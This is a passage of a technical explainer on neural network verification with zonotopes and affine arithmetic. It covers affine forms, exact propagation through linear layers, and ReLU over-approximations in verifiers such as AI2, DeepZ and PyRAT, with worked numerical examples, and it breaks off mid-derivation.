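# Zonotopes and affine arithmetic in neural network verification

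## What is a zonotope, and what is it used to prove about a neural network?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, and zonotopes are one of its standard tools. A zonotope is a convex shape with a centre of symmetry, such as a parallelogram or a regular hexagon, and a computer can store it as a centre point and a list of direction vectors. The verifier encloses the input set in a zonotope, computes a second zonotope that encloses everything the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this for each later layer. If every point of the last zonotope is acceptable, a single pass through the network has proved that it behaves as required on every input in the set. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the technique as well established for properties about the neighbourhood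 of one input.

### The task: a label that cannot change

An image classifier computes one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Small, deliberate changes to an image can alter that answer even when the network is very accurate. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Local robustness is the absence of such examples around one particular input. For an image c with label y and a distance δ, it requires the network to give label y to every image x that satisfies

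|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i.

Each pixel may change by up to δ, independently of the others. The ℓ∞ norm measures distance as the largest change in any coordinate.

Testing cannot prove local robustness, because there are too many images to run, though a single misclassified image is enough to disprove it. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the paper that brought zonotopes into neural network verification, gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which a change of lighting may brighten 84 of the pixels, each by its own amount. With intensities stored as 64-bit numbers, that makes more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images.

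These networks are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each neuron separately. Convolutional layers work the same way, with a weight matrix that consists largely of zeros and repeated entries. For a fixed pattern of positive and negative neuron inputs, the network is a single affine function, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Some verifiers encode the network as a logical formula and use a constraint solver to handle the patterns. This approach can either prove or disprove a property, but Gehr and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it did not scale to the larger convolutional networks.

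Robustness is the most studied requirement, but the same methods can be used to prove any statement of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Its score for doing nothing must stay below 1500 when the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds are within stated limits. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, add requirements on a network's gradients. They also use the results of such analyses to guide training and to explain a network's behaviour.

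### Enclosing every value

The general method behind zonotope verifiers is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for the analysis of ordinary programs. The exact set of values that a computation can reach may be infinite and awkwardly shaped, so the analysis works with a simpler shape that contains it. An abstract domain is a family of such shapes, for example all boxes or all zonotopes. For each layer f the analysis also needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a shape S around the layer's inputs into a shape T(S) around its outputs. (The word has nothing to do with the transformer architecture of language models.)

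An abstract transformer has to be sound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual condition, which in simplified notation reads

f(S) ⊆ T(S) for every shape S in the domain.

So T(S) contains every point the layer can produce from S, and possibly others. Soundness carries over from single layers to whole networks. If each shape contains everything its layer can produce from the previous shape, the final shape contains every output the network can produce from the original set. This guarantee assumes real-number arithmetic, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that it does not by itself cover the rounding in a deployed network.

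To prove local robustness, the verifier checks that label y has the highest score at every point of the final shape. If another label has the highest score at some point, the proof fails, but this does not show that an adversarial example exists. A real input may produce that point, or the enclosures may have added it along the way, and the verifier cannot determine which from the shape alone. It therefore answers either "proved" or "unknown", and it can answer "unknown" even for a robust network if the shapes are too loose.

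### Affine forms and their ranges

The zonotope domain describes the value of each neuron by an affine form:

x = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₚεₚ.

The coefficients a₀, …, aₚ are known numbers. The ε's, called noise symbols, are unknowns that vary independently over [−1, 1]. Each noise symbol stands for one source of uncertainty, and its coefficient gives the size of its effect on this neuron.

The range of x follows directly. A term aᵢεᵢ is largest when εᵢ is 1 for a positive coefficient and −1 for a negative one, and its value is then |aᵢ|. Because the symbols do not constrain one another, all the terms can reach their maximum together. The opposite choice of signs gives the minimum. The range of the neuron is therefore

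[a₀ − Σ|aᵢ|, a₀ + Σ|aᵢ|],

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, p. No narrower interval would do, since x reaches both ends. The form 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄, for instance, ranges over 20 ± 9, from 11 to 29.

For one neuron this is only a roundabout way of writing an interval. Affine forms become useful when several neurons share noise symbols. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, pair the form above with a second one:

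x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄
y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄

The value of y ranges from 6 to 14, but the pair (x, y) cannot reach every point in the rectangle formed by the ranges of x and y. When x is 29, ε₁ must be −1 and ε₃ and ε₄ must both be 1, so y = 11 + ε₂, which lies between 10 and 12. The possible pairs fill an octagon of area 100 inside the rectangle, which has area 144.

### The zonotope

That octagon is a zonotope. In general, take n neurons whose affine forms use p noise symbols, put the constants into a vector c and the other coefficients into an n × p matrix G. The zonotope is the set of joint values

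{c + Gε : ε ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ}.

Each row of G, together with the corresponding entry of c, is the affine form of one neuron. Each column of G is a generator, the vector of one noise symbol's coefficients across all the neurons.

A zonotope can be drawn by starting at its centre and adding one generator at a time. Albarghouthi's two-neuron example is (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂), with centre (2, 3). The generator of ε₁, (1, 1), stretches the centre into the line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The generator of ε₂, (0, 1), slides that segment up and down by one unit, which sweeps out a parallelogram. In the plane, each further generator adds two parallel sides unless it is parallel to an earlier one, so the four symbols in the previous example gave eight sides. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre c because −ε is permitted whenever ε is, so each point c + Gε has a mirror image c − Gε in the set.

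The set of images in the definition of local robustness is exactly one zonotope. It is enough to give each pixel a noise symbol of its own:

xᵢ = cᵢ + δεᵢ.

Each pixel then covers [cᵢ − δ, cᵢ + δ] by the range formula, and the pixels vary independently, as the definition requires, because no two share a symbol. The generator matrix is δ times the identity matrix, and a 28 × 28 greyscale image needs 784 symbols. Sometimes the permitted interval is not centred on the original pixel, for instance because no intensity can exceed 1. The conversion rule in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (Comba and Stolfi, 1993) covers this case by writing any interval [l, u] as (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·ε, with a fresh symbol ε.

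In the brightening task of Gehr and colleagues, pixels with an intensity of at least 1 − δ may be brightened to any value up to 1, and the others stay fixed. For three pixels with intensities 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9 and a bound of δ = 0.2, the affine forms are 0.6, 0.925 + 0.075ε₁ and 0.95 + 0.05ε₂. The zonotope again contains exactly the permitted images.

Zonotopes fit other neighbourhoods less well. If the distance between images is Euclidean, the neighbourhood is a ball, which a zonotope can only approximate because its faces are flat. Albarghouthi notes that no zonotope is the best approximation, because one with more faces can always fit more closely. Gehr and colleagues suggest covering rotations and translations of an image with several zonotopes.

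To show that label y always scores higher than label j at the output, the verifier subtracts j's affine form from y's, symbol by symbol, and checks that the minimum of the difference is positive. With ten labels, this takes nine subtractions. In Albarghouthi's example, the two scores are 2 + ε₁ and 4 + ε₁ + ε₂. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels ε₁ and leaves 2 + ε₂, which is never below 1, so the second label scores higher at every point.

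The same calculation works for any linear function of the neurons. *From Points to Sets* (2026) states it as follows: the minimum of wᵀz + b over a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is exactly

wᵀc + b − Σ|wᵀgⱼ|.

Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, prove the matching formula for the maximum in any direction and show that these maxima completely determine a centred zonotope. When the requirement is a set of linear inequalities that must all hold, a verifier can use the formula to do the final check without adding error, so any looseness comes from the earlier analysis of the layers.

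### Between boxes and polyhedra

Boxes are the simplest abstract domain. They store a separate interval for each neuron but don't record how neurons vary together. Convex polyhedra are at the other end of the range, and any finite set of linear inequalities defines one. Zonotopes lie between the two, since every box is a zonotope and every zonotope is a convex polyhedron.

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). They enclose the points in one shape from each domain and count the points with integer coordinates in each shape. They then apply an affine map whose first output is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and ask whether y₁ ≥ −2 always holds. It holds for the four original points, where the smallest value of y₁ is −1.

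| Enclosure | Definition | Integer points | Smallest y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Zonotope | (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) | 7 | −2 |
| Polyhedron | x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | 5 | −1 |

The only extra point in the polyhedron is (1, 2), which lies halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 3), so any convex shape around the four points must contain it. The zonotope is symmetric about its centre, (1, 2), so it must also contain the mirror images of (0, 1) and (2, 2), which are (2, 3) and (0, 2). The box adds two more points, the corners (0, 3) and (2, 1). It fails to prove a true property because y₁ is −3 at the spurious point (0, 3). The zonotope proves the property because y₁ is 0 at its centre and the three generators contribute 0.5, 1 and 0.5, giving a minimum of −2, which exactly meets the required bound.

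More precise shapes require more storage or computation. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope needs a coefficient for every pair of neuron and noise symbol, though the verifier can still compute its bounds by adding absolute values. To bound a neuron over a general polyhedron, the verifier must solve a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a large network would require solving a great many of them.

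### Origins

Affine forms long predate their use on neural networks. Ramon Moore introduced interval arithmetic in the 1960s to compute guaranteed bounds, but its intervals can become too wide to be useful in long calculations because it treats related quantities as independent. Comba and Stolfi proposed affine arithmetic in 1993 to address this problem. Their applications came from computer graphics, such as finding where a ray of light meets a surface. They noted that the joint range of several affine forms is a centre-symmetric polytope, the projection of a higher-dimensional cube. A decade later, Stolfi and de Figueiredo called this shape a zonotope.

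Researchers in program analysis took up the idea next. In *Static Analysis of Numerical Algorithms*, Goubault and Putot (2006) built an abstract domain on affine arithmetic to bound the rounding errors of numerical programs, and implemented it in an analyser called FLUCTUAT. *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, by Delmas, Goubault and colleagues, describes work by Airbus engineers and researchers at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, to apply the tool to flight-control software. In the same years, control theorists were using zonotopes to compute which states a physical system can reach. Albarghouthi credits one of them, Antoine Girard, with the first zonotope domain, in 2005.

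The ordering in the four-point example does not always hold when a whole program is analysed. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2009), in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, analysed five steps of an industrial routine for inverse square roots, on numbers A between 16 and 20. The true value of √A lies between 4 and about 4.47. Boxes gave the bounds [0.51, 8.44] almost instantly. Zonotopes gave [3.97, 4.51] in about a millisecond, while polyhedra took 310 seconds and gave [2.22, 6.56]. A polyhedron can enclose a given set at least as tightly as a zonotope, but the analysis also has to compute the enclosure, and affine forms handle multiplication better. On a linear filter, which has no such products, polyhedra gave exact bounds and zonotopes came close with much less computation.

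In program analysis, zonotopes were known to handle tests such as "if x ≥ 0" poorly, because a test cuts the set of values in two and a piece of a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) addressed this by combining zonotopes with other domains, including intervals and polyhedra. Gehr and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied zonotopes to neural networks in 2018, because a ReLU tests whether its input is positive, returning the input if it is and zero otherwise. Their verifier, AI2, splits the zonotope at zero with a meet, an operation that encloses the intersection of a shape with a constraint. It processes the two cases separately, then combines them with a join, which encloses the union of two shapes. Both operations can add spurious points, whereas the affine part of a layer adds none.

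## How do shared noise symbols record the correlations between neurons?

In verification, two neurons are correlated when the value of one restricts the values the other can take; the term does not refer to probability. A zonotope records these restrictions in the coefficients of the noise symbols that the neurons' affine forms share. The restrictions can tighten the bounds on the result when a later layer adds or subtracts the neurons.

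### The smallest case: x − x

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and a program computes x − x. Interval arithmetic computes [a, b] − [c, d] as [a − d, b − c], so it returns [−2, 2], twice as wide as the interval for x, although the true answer is 0. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall use this example in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier developed at CEA. The range [−2, 2] would be correct for the difference of two unrelated quantities between −1 and 1, but the endpoints don't record that the two quantities here are the same.

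If x ranges over [−1, 1], affine arithmetic can write it as ε₁, so x − x = ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. Longer forms also cancel symbol by symbol. Two forms with the same range don't necessarily cancel, however. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) contrasts x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ with x′ = x₀ − x₁ε₁, which has the same range but falls when x rises. Their difference is 2x₁ε₁, whose true range is twice as wide as that of x.

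Most pairs of neurons lie between these extremes. If a symbol has coefficient a in one form and b in the other, it adds |a − b| to the half-width of their difference, while interval subtraction would add |a| + |b|. The affine calculation therefore saves 2·min(|a|, |b|) when a and b have the same sign, and nothing when they have opposite signs. For a sum, the two cases are reversed.

Albarghouthi turns the x − x example into a tiny network that computes −x in one node and adds x to it in the next. For inputs between 0 and 1, intervals give the output range [−1, 1] and zonotopes give exactly 0. Terms rarely cancel completely in realistic networks, but they often cancel partially because the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs.

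In the running example of *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from two inputs between 0 and 1. Intervals give the exact range of each neuron, [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The second layer adds the two neurons. Ignoring the ReLUs in between, the sum is 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 2, but intervals give [−1, 3]. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, the two neurons have the forms 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. The ε₂ terms cancel when the neurons are added, leaving 1 + ε₁, which has the correct range.

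### Affine layers lose nothing

The same bookkeeping works for a whole layer at once. Let a zonotope have centre c and generator matrix G, and let the layer compute Wx + b. Any point of the zonotope is c + Gε for some ε in [−1, 1]ᵖ, and the layer sends it to

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The right-hand side is a point of the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. Conversely, every point of this zonotope has that form for some ε in the cube, so it is the layer's output for the point c + Gε of the input zonotope. The new zonotope is therefore exactly the set of outputs the layer produces from the input zonotope. The layer adds no new symbols, and the bias only moves the centre.

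The proof shows that the sets are equal and that each output point keeps the ε of the input point it came from. *Differential Zonotopes* states the second fact as a separate property. If we fix the values of the first few symbols, the new zonotope still contains exactly the layer's outputs for the points that remain.

Each column of WG is W times an old generator. The verifier can therefore process an affine layer by running it on the centre as usual and on each of the p generators without the bias. This takes about as much computation as running the layer on p + 1 ordinary inputs.

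The four-point example of Gehr and colleagues shows the calculation in full. The zonotope is

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

and the layer computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Substituting the forms gives

y₁ = 2(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂) − (2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃
y₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

So the zonotope bounds y₁ within [−2, 2], while interval arithmetic on the box gives [0, 4] − [1, 3] = [−3, 3], which is too loose to prove y₁ ≥ −2.

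The zonotope and the box give the same ranges for x₁ and x₂. Their lower bounds on 2x₁ − x₂ differ only because of ε₁, which has coefficient 1 in 2x₁ and 0.5 in x₂. Since the signs agree, the ε₁ terms partly cancel in the subtraction, which raises the lower bound by 2 × 0.5 = 1, from the box's −3 to the zonotope's −2. The zonotope excludes the box's spurious corner (0, 3) because x₁ = 0 forces ε₁ = −1, and x₂ is then at most 2. The remaining gap between −2 and the true minimum of −1 comes from enclosing the four points in a zonotope, not from the affine layer.

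### Convolutions and residual additions

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each window. Before the ReLU, this is an affine map. Gehr and colleagues give an example with a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 filter that has weights 1 and 0 in its top row, −1 and 2 in its bottom row, and a bias of 1. The filter fits in nine positions, so the map's matrix has nine rows and sixteen columns. Each row has the four weights in the columns for the pixels in that window and zeros elsewhere. The proof above applies to this map without change.

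Neighbouring windows overlap, which correlates their outputs. In this example, the pixel in the second row and second column has weight 2 in the first output and −1 in the output to its right. If every pixel can vary by δ, each of the two outputs can vary by 4δ. Their sum can vary by only 6δ, rather than the 8δ that intervals would give, because the shared pixel pushes the outputs in opposite directions.

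Residual networks have connections that skip some layers and add those layers' input h to their output F(h). This addition is also an affine map, because it multiplies the stacked vector of h and F(h) by the matrix (I I), two identity matrices side by side. The verifier therefore adds the two affine forms of each neuron. Suppose that a neuron's form is ε₁ in h and −0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ in F(h), where ε₂ stands for an approximation error made inside F. The sum is 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, which lies in [−0.6, 0.6], while adding the separate ranges gives [−1.6, 1.6].

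This works only if the verifier keeps the affine form of h, with the same symbols, until the addition. The addition is exact, though F(h) may already contain errors from its ReLUs. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues applied their zonotope verifier DeepZ to a residual network with 71,650 hidden units.

### Subtract the scores before taking ranges

The final check of the class scores, which subtracts affine forms, relies on the same cancellation. Lemesle and colleagues give a case in which the verifier must prove y₀ ≤ y₁ for two outputs with the forms

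y₀ = −2 + 3ε₀ + 2ε₁
y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3], and subtracting these ranges gives only [−10, 6]. Subtracting the affine forms instead gives y₀ − y₁ = −2 + 2ε₀, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. Each symbol's coefficient has the same sign in both forms, so by the rule above the two symbols lower the upper bound by 2 and 4, from 6 to 0.

Once the verifier takes a range, it can no longer recover the coefficients. *FPDetect* (2020), which concerns rounding errors in numerical programs, concludes that analyses in general should delay this step as long as possible. PyRAT delays it by appending a matrix multiplication to the network, so that the network outputs the differences used in the property.

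*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses a more general version of this check, in which an output y is forbidden if it satisfies all of a set of linear inequalities aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ. If the minimum of aᵢᵀy over the output zonotope exceeds bᵢ for some i, the zonotope contains no forbidden output. For a wrong label j, the only inequality is that the correct score minus score j is at most 0. With several inequalities, the test can be inconclusive even when the zonotope avoids the forbidden set, because each inequality may hold somewhere in the zonotope without all of them holding at the same point.

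Subtracting affine forms before computing their ranges also helps inside a network. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each group of neurons, and PyRAT can rewrite it using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Suppose a = 1 + 2ε₁ and b = 2ε₁. Their ranges, [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], overlap, so the larger one can't be determined from the intervals alone. Subtracting the forms cancels the shared term 2ε₁ and leaves exactly 1. The ReLU doesn't change this value, so adding b gives exactly a.

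### Affine forms as functions of the input

Affine forms contain more information than the set of points they describe. In a local robustness problem, pixel i starts as cᵢ + δεᵢ, so the value of εᵢ determines the pixel's value. If no layer changes the meaning of these symbols, the affine form of a later neuron is an approximate formula for that neuron in terms of the pixels. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, similarly describe affine forms as functions from a program's inputs to the values of its variables. The first symbols represent the inputs, and later ones represent the uncertainty that nonlinear operations introduce.

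In a ReLU network, that uncertainty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose computed input range contains both negative and positive values. Each adds a new symbol for its approximation error. Koller and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two outputs and one unstable ReLU:

x₁ = ε₁/√2, x₂ = ε₂/√2
y₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂
y₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

For the input (0, 0), both ε₁ and ε₂ are 0. The forms then give y₁ = 1 exactly and bound y₂ between 0 and 0.5, depending on the error symbol ε₃. This range contains the true value of y₂, which is 0. The forms thus enclose the output for each individual input, as well as for the whole set.

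Shared symbols also let the verifier trace a condition on the outputs back to the inputs. Suppose that outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are forbidden. By the formula for y₁, these outputs require ε₁ − ε₂ ≥ 1, which describes a triangle covering one eighth of the square of possible inputs. The verifier can discard the other seven eighths as safe and analyse the triangle again. If an output form contains error symbols, the verifier must let them take whichever values make the forbidden outcome easiest to reach, so that it discards no unsafe input. Koller and colleagues also take the symbol values at which the output zonotope extends furthest in the forbidden direction and run the network on the corresponding input. If the output is forbidden, that input is a counterexample.

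Two affine forms with the same range can give different bounds in later layers. Neurons with the forms ε₁ and ε₂ both range over [−1, 1]. If a skip connection later subtracts an input whose form is ε₁, the result is 0 for the first neuron and ranges over [−2, 2] for the second.

Even a strictly smaller set can lead to a worse result. In their 2009 framework, Goubault and Putot consider a function f that returns x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise. A program calls f on an input x between −1 and 1 and then computes f(x) − x, which is always 1 or −1. Let y be the value that f returns, and let η₁, η₂ and η₃ be new noise symbols. Two zonotopes that enclose the pairs (x, y) are

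Z₁: x = ε₁, y = ε₁ + η₁
Z₂: x = −0.5η₂ − 0.5η₃, y = −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃.

Z₂ lies inside Z₁ and has half its area, but the calling program still stores its input as ε₁. With Z₁, subtracting that input from y leaves η₁, which lies in [−1, 1]. With Z₂, nothing cancels and the range is [−3, 3], because Z₂ records how y depends on x in symbols that have no connection to the original input. A residual block that subtracts its own input has the same structure, so a verifier that redescribes the block's output in new symbols could lose precision even if the new shape is tighter.

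Set inclusion is therefore a poor measure of which description is more precise. In an earlier paper, *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008), Goubault and Putot rank one description below another only if every later arithmetic expression gives a range contained in the other's. The 2009 framework replaces this with a condition on coefficients. For a description X, let C_X hold the constants and the coefficients of symbols with a fixed meaning, such as the inputs, and let P_X hold the coefficients of the remaining error symbols. Then X is at least as precise as Y if, for every direction t,

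‖(C_X − C_Y)t‖₁ + ‖P_X t‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y t‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The errors allowed in Y must be large enough to cover both the errors in X and any change in the coefficients of the inputs. Taking X = Z₂, Y = Z₁ and t = (1, 1), the left side is 2 + 3 = 5 and the right side is 1, so the smaller zonotope does not count as more precise.

### Which correlations survive

Zonotopes keep linear correlations between neurons that share symbols. They lose nonlinear ones, as squaring a number shows. Goubault and Putot's 2013 paper takes x = 2 + ε₁, for which x² = 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₁². The last term is not affine, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the analysis replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5ε₃ and obtains

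x² ≈ 4.5 + 4ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

The value of ε₁ determines ε₁², but the new symbol ε₃ varies independently of ε₁, so the form ranges over [0, 9] even though x² is never below 1. The form still keeps the linear part of the relationship between x² and x. Subtracting 4x therefore cancels the ε₁ terms and leaves −3.5 + 0.5ε₃, whose range [−4, −3] is exact, while intervals would give [1, 9] − [4, 12] = [−11, 5].

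Affine arithmetic treats errors with separate symbols as independent, even when they are correlated. DeepZ, by Singh and colleagues, processes each ReLU separately and gives every unstable one a new symbol. If two ReLUs receive the same input ε₁, their outputs are always equal, but DeepZ represents them as 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ and 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃. Subtracting them cancels ε₁ and leaves a range of [−0.5, 0.5], although the true difference is 0. Interval arithmetic would give [−1, 1], so sharing ε₁ removes half of the excess width. The other half comes from the separate error symbols ε₂ and ε₃.

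Affine arithmetic can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic on products. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* multiplies a number in [−5, 3] by an unrelated one in [−3, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−9, 15]. The affine forms are −1 + 4ε₁ and −1 + 2ε₂, and their product is 1 − 4ε₁ − 2ε₂ + 8ε₁ε₂. Replacing ε₁ε₂ with a new noise symbol gives 1 ± 14, or [−13, 15]. Intervals can also give tighter bounds on a single neuron after a ReLU, since their lower bound there is never negative. PyRAT therefore runs a box analysis alongside its zonotopes by default and can intersect the two results.

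## How is a zonotope passed through a ReLU?

Affine layers transform zonotopes exactly, so once a zonotope encloses the inputs of a ReLU network, only the ReLUs add error. A neuron with value x before the ReLU has value y = max(0, x) after it, and the affine form of x gives a range [l, u]. The ReLU adds no error if l ≥ 0, because y then has the same affine form as x, or if u ≤ 0, because y is then always 0.

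The ReLU is unstable when l < 0 < u. The possible pairs (x, y) then form a line with a bend at zero. Zonotopes are convex, so a zonotope that contains the bent line must also contain other points, and verifiers differ in which extra points their zonotopes include.

### Splitting at zero

AI2 splits the zonotope at zero for one neuron in a layer at a time. It encloses the parts where the neuron's input x satisfies x ≥ 0 and x < 0 in separate zonotopes (the two meets), sets the neuron to zero in the second, and encloses both in a single zonotope (the join) before moving on to the next neuron.

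Gehr and colleagues work through these steps on their four-point example. After the affine map, the two neurons have the forms

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃
x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

Since x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [1, 3], only the first ReLU is unstable. The part of the zonotope with x₁ ≥ 0 is not a zonotope, so AI2 encloses it in one by keeping both affine forms and restricting ε₂ to [0, 1]. It encloses the other part by restricting ε₂ to [−1, 0]. Setting x₁ to zero flattens the second enclosure into the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The first enclosure already contains this segment, so the join returns the first enclosure unchanged.

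The property to prove in this example is that the second output is never smaller than the first. The proof succeeds because their difference, 2 − ε₂ + ε₃, is never below 0 with ε₂ between 0 and 1. The same zonotope cannot be used to prove that the first output is non-negative, which is true of every ReLU output, because it contains points such as (−1, 2) that the meet with x₁ ≥ 0 should have removed.

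Restricting ε₂ also means that an input's original symbol values may no longer give its output. The input with ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −0.5 and ε₃ = −1 gives the point (0.5, 2), which the ReLUs do not change. The final zonotope contains (0.5, 2), but only at other symbol values, such as ε₁ = ε₃ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5. The zonotope is sound as a set of points, but the verifier can no longer safely cancel shared symbols when it subtracts an earlier layer's form from it.

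Singh and colleagues call AI2's treatment of ReLUs slow and imprecise, and blame the join in particular. AI2 has to process the neurons one at a time, because the meet for the second neuron starts from the join for the first, and any spurious points from one step carry over to the next. Each operation also involves the whole zonotope, which has np coefficients for n neurons and p noise symbols. A join that touched each coefficient only once would take about np steps, or about n²p for a layer of n unstable ReLUs, and an accurate join takes more.

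AI2 can delay some of the joins by keeping several zonotopes at once. Their number could double at every unstable ReLU, so AI2 sets a limit, between 2 and 128 in the experiments. Whenever the number exceeds the limit, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres.

### Two parallel lines

DeepZ replaces the split with a formula. It encloses the bent line in a parallelogram with two vertical sides, at x = l and x = u, and two sides of equal slope λ. A parallelogram of this kind translates directly into an affine form. If y lies between λx + a and λx + b for every x in [l, u], then

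y = λx + (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)·ε_new

covers every possible pair. The term λx copies all the noise symbols of x, scaled by λ, so y remains correlated with x and with every neuron that shares its symbols. The new symbol fills the vertical gap between the two lines.

For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the verifier needs the smallest and largest values of max(0, x) − λx. This difference equals −λx to the left of zero and (1 − λ)x to the right, so it falls to 0 at x = 0 and then rises again. Its minimum is 0. Its maximum is at one end of the range, where it equals −λl or (1 − λ)u. The lower line is therefore y = λx, and the upper line is y = λx + h, with

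h = max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

Slopes outside [0, 1] only widen the gap. The parallelogram has width u − l and vertical height h, so its area is

(1 − λ)·u·(u − l) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l),
λ·(−l)·(u − l) for u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises. They meet at λ = u/(u − l), where the area is smallest. There the gap is h = −ul/(u − l), and half of it goes into the constant and half into the new symbol. DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU is thus

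y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

If x = ε₁, then l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and the rule gives y = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. If x ranges over [−1, 3] instead, the slope λ rises to 0.75 because the ReLU leaves most of the range unchanged. As l approaches 0, λ approaches 1 and μ approaches 0, so the rule approaches the exact rule for a stable active neuron, y = x. As u approaches 0, λ and μ both approach 0, so the rule approaches the exact rule for a stable inactive neuron, y = 0.

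The best slope is that of the chord between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). *PaRoT* (2020) uses the chord slope to find the smallest parallelogram for any convex or concave activation function, including ReLU. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) derives the same slope by finding the line λx + b with the smallest worst-case vertical distance from the ReLU. The two problems have the same answer because the parallelogram's width is fixed, so minimizing its area also minimizes the vertical gap.

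To apply the rule, the verifier computes l and u from the coefficients of x, multiplies those coefficients by λ, adds μ to the constant and writes μ in a new column of the generator matrix. This takes time proportional to p for each neuron, or np for a layer. Each neuron's new form is independent of the others, so the verifier can process the neurons in any order or in parallel. Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would be a more direct goal than minimising the area for each neuron separately, but Singh and colleagues rejected it because it would take too much computation. It would also make the neurons' new forms depend on one another.

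The derivation above shows that the rule is sound, and software can also check this. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) expresses DeepZ in ConstraintFlow, a language for describing neural network verifiers, and proves it sound with an automatic procedure called ProveSound.

### Twice the area of the triangle

The smallest convex shape around the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Albarghouthi describes it by three inequalities:

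y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's base along the x-axis has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −ul/2. DeepZ's parallelogram has area h(u − l) = −ul, twice as much. The two shapes have the same upper edge, so all the excess lies below the triangle, in one region to the left of zero where y is negative and another to the right where y is less than x.

No choice of zonotope removes the factor of two. A zonotope is convex and has a centre of symmetry, and any such shape that contains a triangle must also contain the triangle's mirror image through that centre. Wherever the centre lies, the smallest convex shape containing both has at least twice the triangle's area.

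The region on the left produces impossible values. At x = l, the lower edge of the parallelogram is at

λl = ul/(u − l),

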